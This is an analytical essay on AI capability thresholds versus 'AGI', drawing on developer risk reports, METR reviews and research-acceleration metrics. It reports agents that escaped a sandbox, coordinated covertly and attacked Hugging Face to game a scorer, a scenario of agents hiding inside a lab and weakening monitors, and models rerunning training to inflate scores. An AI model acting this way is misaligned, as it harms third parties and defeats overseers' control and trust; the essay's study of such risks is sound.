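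Benthall (2015), in *Don't Fear the Reaper*, made an early version of this argument in a critique of Nick Bostrom's book *Superintelligence*. Bostrom argued that a machine would improve its own intelligence because greater intelligence helps with almost any goal. Each improvement would make the next easier to find, so the machine would soon gain enough of a technological lead to dominate the world, and its goals probably wouldn't match human values. Bostrom defined superintelligence as greatly exceeding human performance "in virtually all domains of interest". Benthall pointed out that the argument doesn't depend on ability in most of those domains. A machine that couldn't write a decent novel could still start this process if it was good enough at improving itself.

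Benthall therefore proposed studying the few tasks the argument relies on. Bostrom had listed six "superpowers" that would speed up a takeover: improving intelligence, strategizing, manipulating people, hacking, researching technology and producing wealth. These resemble the abilities that developers now track. But Benthall chose to analyze prediction, partly because it is useful for many other tasks, including hacking and manipulation. An ability with so many uses is hard to call narrow, so his analysis still depends partly on generality.

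### Where dangerous skills come from

Recent results in biology suggest that dangerous skills can appear in systems that were not built for a dangerous field, which would mean that evaluators cannot concentrate only on specialized systems. In November 2026, OpenAI's *GPT-6 models demonstrate intrinsic protein-design capabilities* reported that general-purpose models had designed new proteins using reasoning and code, work that scientists usually do with specialized biology models.

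In the main experiment, GPT-6.2 designed very small proteins meant to attach to five human proteins. *OpenAI Says GPT-6 Can Design Proteins* (Faisal, 2026) reports that a laboratory made 322 of the designs and that 35, about 11 percent, showed evidence of binding. Every target had at least one success, though a single target accounted for 18 of the 35. Specialized models still did part of the work. One filled in the amino acid sequence for each shape that GPT-6.2 proposed, and two others chose which designs to make.

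The general model's performance was also uneven. It scored 93 percent on a test of predicting how molecules fit together, while a specialized system scored 50 percent. But when predicting a protein's full structure from its sequence, OpenAI's best internal model averaged 0.38 on a scale where 1 is a perfect match, compared with 0.93 for a specialized model. Some of the general model's scores may partly reflect memorization, because the test structures were public. No one could have predicted which of these tasks GPT-6.2 could do just from knowing that it is a general model.

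The protein design result shows that specialized biological ability can come with general training, although designing a protein that binds to something isn't a weapons skill. Tests of riskier knowledge show something similar. In its *GPT-5.6 Sol Pre-Release Testing Report*, the biosecurity group SecureBio reports that OpenAI's general-purpose flagship, with its biological content filters switched off, beat every model the group had previously tested on three of four knowledge benchmarks. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) cites research in which leading language models were better than PhD-level experts at helping to develop virology lab protocols.

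These results support the generality thesis as an account of where dangerous skills come from, but they don't show that breadth itself causes the harm. Most surgeons learn to operate after a broad medical education, but a hospital that needs a kidney transplant surgeon checks for skill in kidney transplants. Similarly, a developer should test every general model specifically for dangerous biological abilities, even if nobody trained it for biology.

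Dangerous abilities also reach their thresholds at different times. In August 2026, OpenAI judged that its updated GPT-5.6 models were below its High level for AI self-improvement, although it had already rated GPT-5.6 Sol as High for cyber capabilities. OpenAI says a later model, Astra, meets its Critical threshold for cybersecurity. Astra scored 100 percent on ExploitBench, a test of turning known software flaws into working attacks, up from 78.5 percent for GPT-5.6 Sol. A company that planned to strengthen its cyber safeguards only when experts agreed that AGI had arrived would still have had no reason to do so. This is good evidence that the danger comes from particular abilities, but all of these models are general, so growing breadth may still be a useful early warning.

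### The break-in at Hugging Face

The clearest case of AI agents causing serious harm on their own happened in July 2026, two months before OpenAI spoke of an "AGI era". OpenAI was testing the hacking skills of several models that had weaker safeguards than its products. The agents were supposed to work separately and without internet access, but they found a way to exchange messages, got online, and broke into systems belonging to OpenAI and to Hugging Face, a platform where people share AI models and data. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) reports that the hack lasted several days and that the agents coordinated it on an unapproved message board.

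Ajeya Cotra, one of the investigators, writes in *the hugging face attack surprised me* (2026) that about 1,200 agents communicated with one another and about 700 worked together on the attack. Their main message board collected more than 70,000 messages and files in under a week. The agents had already found a way to get the answers to their test, which Cotra had assumed they were after, but they believed that an automated scorer would also check how they had got them. Most of the agents that attacked Hugging Face were looking for information that would help them fool the scorer. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), the company's scorer didn't check how agents got their answers, so the attack didn't improve the agents' scores.

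Much of this fits the generality thesis. The agents divided the work among themselves, and some risked failing their own tasks to learn something useful for the group. Some stopped thinking about their tasks and began collecting access and information that might be useful later. When OpenAI rebuilt the system that held their first message board, deleting the board as a side effect, the agents set up another. Because the deletion was incidental, they were not quite persisting against people trying to stop them. But nobody had planned for agents to respond to a hard test by attacking another company.

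The specific-abilities thesis explains other parts of the incident better. Nearly everything the agents achieved depended on hacking, an ability OpenAI already tracked. Most of the activity came from an internal research model comparable in scale to GPT-5.6 Sol, and its skill at accounting or law made no difference. The agents were also far from a single coherent mind, since they got in one another's way and ignored requests to pause. The harm was serious but limited. The agents took some private data from Hugging Face, but OpenAI says its own customers' data was unaffected. We can't tell from a break-in on this scale which abilities a catastrophe would require.

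The incident does reveal a gap in lists of thresholds. OpenAI says the agents amplified their capabilities "well beyond what any individual agent might achieve alone" by pooling their work. A threshold for one model's hacking skill doesn't measure what hundreds of copies can do together. OpenAI could add a test for groups of agents and now has good reason to, but its evaluators hadn't shown the need for one before the incident.

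### The evidence on loss of control

Generality should matter most for the danger of losing control of an AI, because the AI itself has to do the planning. Uuk and colleagues assessed 19 studies for evidence of eight properties that writers on this danger consider important. Some studies covered more than one property. For each study, three raters judged whether the researchers had measured what they meant to measure, whether they had covered all of it, and whether the result would hold outside the experiment.

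| Property | Meaning | Assessments | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agency | Acting on plans without supervision | 3 | Weakly plausible |
| Autonomous replication | Making and maintaining copies of itself | 2 | Speculative |
| Goal misgeneralization | Learning a goal that matches the intended one only in training | 1 | Weakly plausible |
| Persuasion | Changing people's minds | 2 | Weakly plausible |
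| Reward hacking | Exploiting flaws in how people score it | 2 | Weakly plausible |
| Self-preservation | Resisting shutdown | 2 | Weakly plausible |
| Situational awareness | Knowing what it is and what situation it is in | 6 | Weakly implausible |
| Strategic deception | Causing false beliefs to get what it wants | 7 | Weakly plausible |

"Plausible" here describes the strength and direction of the evidence, not how likely the danger is. Loss of control is rated "weakly plausible" overall, more because experiments used artificial setups than because they found nothing. If the raters scored more leniently, agency and strategic deception would become "highly plausible", and situational awareness would change from "weakly implausible" to "weakly plausible".

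The review treats generality as one part of agency. The studies of agency found that AI could work independently on coding and other technical tasks, but none tested whether this ability carries over to dangerous fields without more training or instruction, as the generality thesis predicts. The review covers only systems available up to mid-2025, and the Hugging Face incident is a newer example. OpenAI thinks its agents' unauthorized communication began when they generalized from training in which they were allowed to collaborate using tools it gave them. They then collaborated without those tools. This was a real attack, outside the artificial conditions that weakened the earlier studies, but it is one incident and mostly concerns one model.

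The ability to help with weapons or cyberattacks can justify a response by itself, but losing control of a system requires several of the eight properties at once. An AI that resists being shut down but can't deceive anyone or copy itself is a problem its operators can deal with. Uuk and colleagues decline to combine their eight verdicts into one estimate because nobody has a tested model of how the properties interact. For example, situational awareness may be necessary for some kinds of deception, since an AI can't behave well only during tests unless it can recognize them.

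### Below every threshold

A group can have an ability that none of its members has. In *Distributional AGI Safety* (2025), Tomašev, Franklin and colleagues at Google DeepMind give the harmless example of a financial report that none of the four agents involved could produce alone. One agent searches for news and company filings, another extracts the figures, a third writes code to analyze trends, and a fourth assigns the tasks and combines the results. Tomašev and colleagues suggest that AGI itself might first appear as a "patchwork" of such agents.

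The same thing can happen with dangerous abilities. Suppose an AI could keep a hidden copy of itself running inside a company only if it got into a protected system, persuaded an employee to approve a request, and concealed its activity from monitors. The company tests two models on each of these abilities separately and responds if either model succeeds in at least 70 percent of trials on any one of them.

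| Model | Getting in | Persuading | Concealing | Thresholds reached | Chance of all three in one attempt | Chance of at least one success in ten attempts |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Specialist | 75% | 5% | 5% | One | 0.2% | 2% |
| All-rounder | 60% | 60% | 60% | None | 22% | 91% |

The all-rounder's chance of succeeding in one attempt is 0.6 × 0.6 × 0.6, or about 0.22. Its chance of failing ten times in a row is 0.784¹⁰, or about 0.09, so its chance of succeeding at least once is about 0.91. The company would respond to the specialist and ignore the all-rounder, although the all-rounder is more than a hundred times as likely to succeed in a single attempt.

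These figures assume that success at one step doesn't affect the next and that a failed attempt doesn't alert the company. If the first failure did alert the company, the all-rounder would get only one attempt, but its 22 percent chance of success would still be alarming. The all-rounder also has to think of the plan and carry it out in the right order, or have a person do that for it. A human attacker can combine the skills of several narrow tools, so generality adds less to the danger of misuse than to the danger of AI acting alone.

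Lowering the thresholds would help, but the company would also have to respond to models with little chance of success. To keep the chance of success in one attempt below 1 percent, it would have to respond whenever a model reached about 21 percent on any of the three tests. That would include a model that scored 25 percent on one test and 5 percent on the others, whose chance of success is about 0.06 percent. Testing the whole sequence in a realistic simulation would be better. Google DeepMind's method, which works out the minimal set of capabilities for each path to harm, already allows for such combinations.

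However, a developer can test a combination only after someone has thought of it. Ten abilities can form 1,013 combinations of two or more, and varying the order of the steps and the tools available multiplies the possibilities. *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (2026), a workshop report, warns that methods which examine capabilities in isolation miss how they interact. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus* points out that the worst behavior evaluators find is usually a lower bound on the worst a model could do. A broader model may exceed that bound by more.

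The generality thesis is right that a list of separate abilities leaves out planning across domains. But the term "AGI" wouldn't fill that gap, because many definitions would exclude the all-rounder, which succeeds at only 60 percent of tasks of each kind. Evaluators could instead give a model a goal in a sealed simulation, let it choose its own method, and see what it does. This would test planning across domains directly, without requiring a decision about whether the model is generally intelligent.

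### Does the risk jump?

Whether one threshold could stand in for "AGI" depends partly on whether the risk rises sharply at some point. Narayanan and Kapoor, as their essay on milestones argued, expect no level of capability to bring a sudden change. Bostrom expected one from self-improvement, and Benthall used Bostrom's own formula to show what that expectation depends on:

*dI/dt = O / R*

The left side is how fast the system's intelligence, *I*, grows. *O* is the effort that goes into improving it, and *R* is its "recalcitrance", or resistance to improvement. Suppose intelligence starts at 1 and the effort is 0.5*I* + 0.5, where 0.5*I* comes from the system and 0.5 from human researchers. If *R* stays at 1, growth is exponential and intelligence reaches about 296 after ten units of time. If improvements get harder to find, so that *R* also equals 0.5*I* + 0.5, intelligence grows by exactly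 1 per unit of time and reaches only 11 over the same period. These numbers don't correspond to any meaningful scale, but they show how much growth depends on *R*. Benthall observes that Bostrom didn't consider that *R* might rise.

Benthall argues that a system would find it increasingly hard to improve its own ability to predict. Its calculations can't become more accurate once they are exact, or run faster than its hardware allows. Its starting assumptions are by definition whatever it hasn't learned from data, so it has no intelligent way to improve them by itself. It also has to get new data from the outside world. These limits are real, but Benthall doesn't show how close AI is to any of them, and a system far below them can still improve a great deal. He also considers a system that improves itself without outside help, whereas AI that does research inside a company gets new chips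 and data from the company.

Even the exponential version has no single point where risk jumps. Its growth looks sudden only to people who react slowly. If one unit of time were a decade, governments would have a century to adjust to the rise from 1 to 296, but if it were a month, they would have less than a year. So the speed of AI research, which METR and the companies have begun to measure, matters more than whether the growth counts as an explosion.

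Cotra describes a different kind of jump. If AI agents do most of a company's research, they also help build, test and monitor later models. Cotra fears that a group of agents could keep a hidden operation running inside an AI company, draw newer and more capable models into it, and weaken the systems meant to catch it. As the company handed over more of its work, the group could come to control how future AI develops. By then, governments and armies might depend on the same systems. Cotra wrote in August 2026 that leading agents would probably be capable of setting up such an operation within six months, but this forecast did not extend to a takeover.

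Each later step depends on people continuing to hand over work without noticing what is wrong. The Hugging Face incident is mixed evidence on whether they would. An OpenAI team saw signs of the agents' messages and internet use in late May, but the people who handled a related security problem in early July didn't know how significant those signs were, and the company began stopping the agents only on July 19. But the agents had made little effort to hide from people, and OpenAI did stop them. Uuk and colleagues' review can't settle the question because it leaves out cases in which people gradually lose control by delegating decisions to AI.

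A group of agents could also become dangerous without any member changing. *Role differentiation as ignition of a collective information engine* (2026) models populations of agents that settle into complementary roles, such as coder and reviewer. In the model, an operator can produce system-wide coordination just by improving how the agents communicate, and tests of individual agents wouldn't detect the change. More capable agents can sustain more roles, so the size of the effect still depends on ability. Tomašev and colleagues think a patchwork AGI could emerge gradually, or suddenly when someone introduces better software for assigning tasks, and that there might be no clear moment when it arrives. They suggest monitoring what the most capable groups of agents can do and how fast their abilities are growing.

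Cotra and the skeptics about sudden jumps both think AI's power depends heavily on what people let it do. They disagree about whether people will notice in time that they have handed over too much power, and whether they will still be able to take it back. An ability threshold for automated AI research covers only part of that problem. Anthropic's threshold for misaligned AI covers more of it, because it also depends on how people use a model.

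## Have the thresholds proved clearer than AGI?

Since 2025, developers have applied capability thresholds to models often enough that we can judge how well the thresholds work in practice. If a threshold is clear, people with the same evidence should usually agree on whether a model has crossed it, and its meaning should stay the same when crossing it becomes expensive.

### What the developers decided

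Companies made some of the early decisions without proof that a model had crossed a threshold. When Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 in May 2025, it added stronger safeguards against help with biological and similar weapons. The company said in *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* that it hadn't determined whether the model had passed the threshold but could no longer clearly rule it out. Two months later, OpenAI treated ChatGPT agent, which could browse the web and run code for its users, as High for biological and chemical risk. OpenAI had no definitive evidence that the product could help a novice cause severe harm. In its technical report on Gemini 2.5, Google DeepMind placed Gemini 2.5 Pro past the alert threshold for cyberattacks but below the critical level.

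| Date | Developer and model | Threshold | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| May 2025 | Anthropic, Claude Opus 4 | Help with biological and similar weapons | Couldn't rule it out, so added safeguards |
| June 2025 | Google DeepMind, Gemini 2.5 Pro | Help with cyberattacks | Past the alert threshold, below the critical level |
| July 2025 | OpenAI, ChatGPT agent | High for biology and chemistry | Treated it as High as a precaution |
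| February 2026 | Anthropic, Claude Opus 4.6 | Automated research | Risk very low |
| August 2026 | OpenAI, updated GPT-5.6 models | High for self-improvement | Below the threshold |
| August 2026 | Anthropic, models as of July 15 | Automated AI research | Risk low, research not yet twice as fast |
| November 2026 | Anthropic | Automated AI research | "May imminently meet" the threshold |

A model can be clearly below the threshold in one area but not in another. Anthropic couldn't rule out the weapons threshold for Claude Opus 4 but did rule out the next threshold for autonomy, as METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025) notes.

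In 2025, Anthropic and OpenAI acted while unsure whether their models had crossed a threshold. Doing so lets a company respond early, but it makes the decision a poor guide to how dangerous a model is, because a model that might barely help a novice and one that would help a great deal are both treated as having crossed the threshold.

Ruling out a threshold requires tests that are hard enough for the best models. According to ai.rud.is' *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a security blogger's reading of Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), Anthropic rated the risk from automated research as low but with noticeably less conviction than before, because its best tests had "saturated", meaning that models score near the top. A saturated test can't distinguish a model that has just become able to do the tasks from one that can do far more. Anthropic therefore had to rely on other evidence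 about how much its models were speeding up its research.

### What the self-improvement numbers measure

Companies and outside researchers published many figures on automated AI research in the second half of 2026. Some of them look contradictory.

| Figure | What it measures | Compared with |
|---|---|---|
| 26 percent at Anthropic, August | Share of AI research and development that Claude led | All such work at the company |
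| No significant speed-up at Google DeepMind, October | Pace at which an internal capability index rises | The company's own trend |
| 15 and 2 percent, Epoch AI, October | Improvement from a training method that an AI devised | Improvement from a method that people devised |
| About 2 times at Anthropic, November | Pace of progress in AI capabilities | March 2024 to October 2025 |
| 1.8 times, METR, November | How fast people reach a given result with Claude Fable 5 | The same task with Claude Opus 4.6 |

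Anthropic published the 26 percent figure in a September post on measuring the pace of AI development. Its own models rated how far Claude had led each piece of work, under human supervision, and the share had been below 1 percent in February. The figure measures how much of the work Claude led, not how fast the work went. Suppose the work Claude now leads used to take 26 of every 100 hours and now takes no time. The other 74 hours remain, so research as a whole is only 1.35 times as fast. To double the speed, people would also have to do the remaining work about one and a half times as fast. They might, since Claude also helps with work it doesn't lead.

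Decrypt's *Google Says AI Isn't Building Itself Yet* (2026) reports that Google DeepMind's capability index kept rising at a steady rate even though AI wrote most of the company's production code. A person still had to steer or contribute to about 88 percent of code changes. One model, Gemini 4 Argon, scored above the trend, which the company attributed to more computing power and organizational investment.

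In an interview published on November 29, however, Google DeepMind's chief, Koray Kavukcuoglu, called recursive self-improvement, meaning AI that helps build its successors, a major factor in the company's recent gains, according to The News International's *Google DeepMind chief credits AI betterment for faster Gemini releases*. Both accounts could be true, because they may use different comparisons. For example, a company's index might still rise by 10 points a year, as it always has, when it would rise by only 6 without AI because new ideas are getting harder to find. AI would then make a major contribution, 4 of the 10 points, but progress would be no faster than before. The two statements may also describe different periods, since the company released more models between them. Still, Kavukcuoglu's remark would do little to help an outsider judge whether Google DeepMind had reached its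 acceleration threshold, which depends on the pace rising substantially above historical rates.

*Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen and Bye, 2026) describes a test by the research group Epoch AI of whether AI could complete a research project by itself. Epoch AI gave GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Fable 5 each 3,000 hours of processor time and told them to invent a technique for improving a model after its initial training. It compared their techniques with Self-Distillation Policy Optimization, a recent method in which a model teaches itself from its earlier mistakes. Neither model had seen the paper that introduced this method.

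On a generous reading, GPT-5.6 Sol achieved 35 percent of the human method's gain, but its technique made training much slower and part of the gain came from outside the task's rules. Owen and Bye estimate 15 percent after correcting for both, and they think Sol mostly copied existing methods. Epoch AI put Fable 5 at 2 percent, and Owen and Bye consider its technique a failure. Newer models that had probably seen the paper in training still didn't fully solve the task, which suggests that models have trouble carrying out ideas, not only coming up with them.

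These percentages don't conflict with Anthropic's 26 percent. An assistant could lead a quarter of a laboratory's work, such as running experiments and fixing code, and still be unable to discover anything alone. *AI agents can't yet do open-ended AI research* warns that most research benchmarks cover only narrow tasks with easily verified results. In a July study of open-ended work, Kirgis and colleagues (2026) had agents do all the engineering on two unpublished research questions, and the people who had worked on those questions rejected both results. This is good evidence that AI can't yet replace a research staff, but only weak evidence about how much it speeds up the staff's work.

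The estimate closest to Anthropic's threshold came from METR, which spent months examining the company's data. AP (2026) summarized the result on November 5 as Anthropic developing its systems about twice as quickly as a year earlier. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (RSI stands for recursive self-improvement), gives the range as roughly 1.3 to 3 times the pace of March 2024 to October 2025, with AI probably responsible for most of the acceleration. Anthropic's threshold is a doubling, so the best estimate is right at that threshold, and the range extends well below and above it.

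In August, Anthropic said that AI had made its research significantly faster, but not yet twice as fast as it would be without AI, according to Benzinga's *Anthropic Raises AI Risk Concerns as Claude Models Show Early Signs* (2026). That statement compares the current pace with the pace Anthropic would have now without AI, while METR's estimate compares it with the past pace. Suppose the pace of progress used to be 1 and is now 2, but would have risen to 1.3 without AI because of more chips. Progress is then twice as fast as before, but only about 1.5 times as fast as it would be without AI, and AI accounts for 0.7 of the increase of 1, or most of it. Anthropic's August statement and METR's estimate could therefore both be true for the same month, but only METR's estimate uses the comparison that Anthropic's July policy calls for.

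### From code and opinions to research

Other measures are easier to collect but further from the question. One is the amount of code. In a July note, METR (2026) worked out what it would mean for research if staff at Anthropic produced eight times as much code. The simplest model is

*U = M^β*

where *U* is the overall gain in research output, *M* is the multiple by which code output has grown, and *β* is the share of researchers' time that goes to coding. If they spend half their time on it and AI doesn't help with anything else, *U* is the square root of 8, or about 2.8.

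This model assumes that extra code can partly make up for a shortage of other work. If code is useful only when matched by other work, eight times as much code adds nothing and *U* stays at 1. If one can fully substitute for the other, *U* is the average of 8 and 1, or 4.5. METR doesn't know which case is closer to the truth for AI research. So even an exact report of how much more code a company writes might not show whether its research has sped up at all.

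People's own estimates of how much AI helps them are also hard to rely on. In a survey that METR (2026) published in May, people reported that AI tools made their work a median of 1.4 to 2 times as valuable, depending on the question, and 3 times as fast. METR's own staff gave the lowest estimates of the change in value of any group. METR suspects this is because they were thinking of past findings that people overestimate how much AI helps. In Anthropic's system card for Opus 4.6, 16 employees estimated their own productivity gains at 30 to 700 percent.

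METR's *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026) reports a more controlled test. Researchers randomly assigned people to work with either Claude Fable 5 or the older Opus 4.6, and gave everyone eight hours to make the same training script run faster. People with Fable 5 needed about 4.4 hours to match what the others achieved in eight, a speedup of about 1.8 times. Random assignment removes much of the guesswork in surveys. But the pilot covered only one task, and people speeding up a script get constant feedback that they wouldn't get when choosing a research direction. The pilot also compared one AI with another, so it can't show how much faster people work with AI than without it.

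Judging what to do next is more central to research. Anthropic compared Claude's choice of next step with a human researcher's at difficult points in real projects. Claude's choice matched the human's 51 percent of the time in November 2025 and 64 percent by April 2026, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code*.

OpenAI's November report, *Research acceleration* (2026), groups its measures into inputs, process and outputs. They include how much staff use agents, what that use costs compared with human labor, how researchers spend their time, how many experiments they run and how fast a capability index rises. Many measures are useful because each has different weaknesses. But a company with a dozen of them can choose which to emphasize, unless its policy specifies which one determines whether a threshold has been crossed.

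### What METR agreed with and what it found inadequate

METR reviewed Anthropic's risk reports three times in 2026. Each time, it accepted the company's overall conclusion about the level of risk but had serious doubts about how Anthropic reached it or where its thresholds stood.

The first review, in May, concerned Anthropic's claim that Opus 4.6 and weaker models posed a very low risk of catastrophe through automated research. METR (2026) wrote that it would probably have disagreed based only on the evidence in Anthropic's original report. It agreed because later evidence, including its own tests, indicated that the model couldn't do research in key fields. METR objected to the small sample, wording and coarse answer options of a staff survey that Anthropic had used as part of its evidence. Anthropic had also counted one missing answer as a "no". More importantly, METR thought the argument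 overlooked the chance that AI could greatly accelerate AI research before automating all of it. After Anthropic proposed changes, METR wrote an updated review, *Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section in the Anthropic Risk Report*, but still didn't think Anthropic's report adequately supported its conclusion.

The October review, *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026), assessed Anthropic's August claim that the risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment in its models was low as of July. Anthropic had just raised its rating from "very low". The reviewers' best guess was that the claim was right, mainly because the models weren't capable enough to do that much harm. They gave much less weight to Anthropic's safeguards and alignment training. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling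 out misalignment", and they weren't confident that the company's methods would have detected a higher risk. Examples that Anthropic withheld from the public version also led them to think its monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

The reasons for agreement matter because some last longer than others. If models are safe mainly because they can't do enough harm, each more capable model weakens the argument, whereas a well-tested safeguard might keep working for several generations. A reassuring result also means little if the method would probably have given it even if the risk were high. Suppose someone is 80 percent sure that the risk is low. The company's method gives a "low" result 95 percent of the time when the risk is low, but also 70 percent of the time when it is high. A "low" result should then raise that person's confidence only from 80 to about 84 percent.

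Jurkovic and colleagues worked only from Anthropic's internal version of the report, and the company could have vetoed publication or cut any part of the review. It made no cuts, and the conclusions didn't change.

METR had much better access for its November work. It agreed in its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) that catastrophic risk from the models of July 15 had been low, but found it plausible that those models had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold. Anthropic had said publicly in August that research wasn't yet twice as fast, so two groups with much of the same private evidence could reach different views about the same models.

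Outsiders can't easily decide between them. The public version of METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) lacks most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. Anthropic removed it, saying it wanted to protect information that could help competitors. METR could still publish its main conclusions about risk, and it described the kinds of evidence that were missing. Much of the missing evidence also had several plausible interpretations, and researchers at both organizations were very unsure how to combine it.

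The next day, Cotra (2026) went further and concluded in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* that Anthropic had already met the policy's two conditions, a doubled pace and a plausible link to automation. Anthropic had just stated in its stock market listing filing that it "may imminently meet" the threshold. Cotra works at METR and relied on its findings, but took no part in the assessment and saw only the public version.

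These disagreements were partly about the evidence and partly about how much evidence should be enough, not about the word "AGI". A threshold that uses the word "plausibly" doesn't specify how much evidence is enough.

### Why naming a test doesn't settle the matter

People have long hoped that a test could make a concept clear. In *The Logic of Modern Physics* (1927), the physicist Percy Bridgman argued that a concept means nothing more than the operations people use to measure it. Einstein had shown that physicists talked about distant events being simultaneous without having said how anyone could check, and Bridgman wanted to spare physics similar surprises. His view, operationalism, would appeal to people tired of arguing about AGI, because it implies that no one should use the term without being able to say how they would test for it.

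The standard objection to defining a concept by its test is that each test then defines its own concept. Measuring a field with a tape and measuring it with beams of light are different operations, so on a strict reading they give two concepts of length. By the same reasoning, Anthropic's 26 percent, METR's doubling and Epoch AI's 15 percent would measure three unrelated things. Nobody could ask which was the best evidence of automated research, because there would be nothing beyond the measurements for them to be evidence of.

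Operationalism also makes it impossible to say that a test is bad. When Anthropic's models reached the top of its research tests, the company concluded that the tests had become too easy, not that the models could replace its researchers. That was sensible, but it required an idea of research ability that went beyond the tests. People who judge thresholds therefore still rely on a partly untested concept, as people who talk about AGI do, although the concept behind a threshold is much narrower.

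Bridgman allowed physicists to use one word for several measurement methods if the methods gave the same results where they overlapped. A surveyor can check a light beam against a tape over 50 meters before trusting it over 50 kilometers. Researchers could do something similar for AI by testing whether staff surveys, controlled trials and capability indexes agree about the same team in the same months. If they did, researchers would have better reason to treat them as measures of one thing.

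Buijsman and Veluwenkamp (2025), in *Measuring the right thing*, suggest a way to choose among measures without treating any of them as the concept itself. The first step is to ask what the concept is for, the second is to choose a more specific version that serves that purpose, and only then does one pick a metric. Their main example is fairness in lending. A bank could aim to approve loans at equal rates across groups, or to make certain kinds of mistake equally often for each group. In simulations they cite, equal approval rates sometimes hurt disadvantaged groups because the bank lent to many members who couldn't repay. Collecting every metric doesn't help, since someone still has to decide which one matters.

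Anthropic set its threshold for AI research to give warning that other dangers may soon develop very quickly. The relevant sense of "automated AI research" is therefore the pace of progress, which the capability index measures better than the share of code or of work that AI does. Someone worried about AI sabotaging its successors would instead look to the 26 percent, which matters a great deal even if research hasn't sped up, because it measures how much of the work people have handed over to AI. Epoch AI has drafted a list of more than sixty research tasks, each with a rating from 0 to 5 for how far AI automates it, that could show which parts of the work people have handed over.

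Choosing a good metric creates another difficulty, which economists call Goodhart's law. In 1975 Charles Goodhart, then at the Bank of England, observed that statistical relationships tend to break down once officials use them for control. People who know that a number will have consequences change how they produce it. For instance, teachers whose pay depends on exam results spend more time on exam technique, and scores become a less reliable measure of what students know.

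A company usually has a reason to want high scores on measures of AGI, because looking close to it attracts attention and investment. Crossing a safety threshold costs money and may delay a release, so the company has a reason to prefer easy explanations for a high score and tests of dangerous abilities that are hard to pass. A company about to sell shares has both incentives at once, because investors may welcome the news that AI is accelerating its research, while its own policy makes the same news costly.

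The models can also distort the numbers. In Epoch AI's experiment, both models reran nearly identical training so that a useless method would look better by chance, and both recognized that this would inflate their scores. Fable 5 described its reruns as "purely to fish for better checkpoints". If scores on a useless method vary with a standard deviation of one point, the best of ten runs will on average overstate the method by about one and a half points. Owen and Bye caught this because they checked the work closely. They might have had more trouble with a model that hid an ability by doing badly on purpose. Anthropic says its risk assessment could be wrong if its models have stronger hidden abilities than it believes.

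### Rules, standards and rewritten promises

Lawyers call a precise threshold a rule and a vague one a standard. A speed limit of 55 miles an hour is a rule, and a duty to drive at a reasonable speed is a standard. In *Rules Versus Standards* (1992), the legal scholar Louis Kaplow explained the difference as one of timing. Lawmakers decide what a rule requires before anyone acts, while courts decide much of what a standard requires afterward. A rule takes more work to write and less to apply, so it makes most sense for situations that come up often. But rules fit some cases badly. A 55-mile-an-hour limit forbids driving at 60 on an empty highway, which may be safe, and allows driving at 50 in fog, which may not be.

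A doubling of the pace of progress works more like a standard than the rule it appears to be, because someone has to choose an index, a baseline period and a way to separate the effect of AI from that of more chips. Kaplow's reasoning suggests that this isn't necessarily a mistake, since no developer has automated its research before and a very exact rule would probably have covered the wrong thing. If Anthropic had written its threshold in 2024 as "AI writes 80 percent of our code", the company would have passed it by mid-2026, when METR still thought the risk from automated research was low.

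A standard depends more on whoever applies it afterward. Developers usually decide whether their own models have crossed a threshold, whereas drivers don't decide whether their own speed was reasonable. Developers also decide whether to change the threshold. Anthropic's list of changes since its previous risk report includes updated thresholds for automated AI research and for new biological and chemical weapons. Mowshowitz, in *Anthropic Risk Report*, predicted that developers will modify a threshold when a model crosses it in a way that seems harmless.

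Some changes have left the thresholds in place but made the requirements for models that cross them easier to meet. In April 2025, OpenAI added a provision that lets it adjust its requirements if a competitor releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. In May 2025, about a week before it released Claude Opus 4 with stronger protections, Anthropic amended its policy so that the security standard no longer had to protect against sophisticated insiders.

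The largest change came in February 2026, when version 3 of Anthropic's policy dropped the company's unilateral commitments to slow down or stop if it couldn't give enough assurance about risk. The AI policy advocate Nathan Calvin's criticisms of the company included this change and a weaker compliance framework that has no binding provisions on internal use of models. Dario Amodei publicly defended both changes as necessary for flexibility. He also listed safety steps Anthropic had taken despite their downsides for the company, such as strong biological safeguards and support for a California AI law. *Anthropic Versus Anthropic* (Mowshowitz, 2026) summarizes the exchange.

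Nobody can foresee every way AI might speed up research, which is a good reason to write a threshold as a flexible standard but a weaker reason to loosen the response to crossing it. A company can reserve judgment about whether its models are dangerous and still promise to stop if it concludes that they are. Amodei's better argument is that a company can raise safety standards across the industry only if it stays at the frontier, and a company that stops alone may not stay there. Whether or not he is right, the February change had little to do with clarity, since even an exact threshold could have been separated from the promise to pause just as easily.

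A response can fail in practice even when it remains in the written policy. According to ai.rud.is, Anthropic disclosed in August that its classifiers, the automatic filters that block dangerous requests, had a gap for eleven months before the company noticed. Anthropic then raised its rating of the risk from known chemical and biological weapons for that period.

### What people can check and correct

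Defenders of thresholds can accept nearly all of this. Their best reply is that mistakes about a threshold are easier to find than mistakes about AGI. METR could point to a specific survey answer that Anthropic had miscounted and a specific step missing from its argument. Anthropic, METR and Cotra later built on one another's written claims. Anthropic stated more exactly what it meant by doubling the pace of progress, METR estimated that pace, and Cotra could argue publicly that the company had crossed its own threshold.

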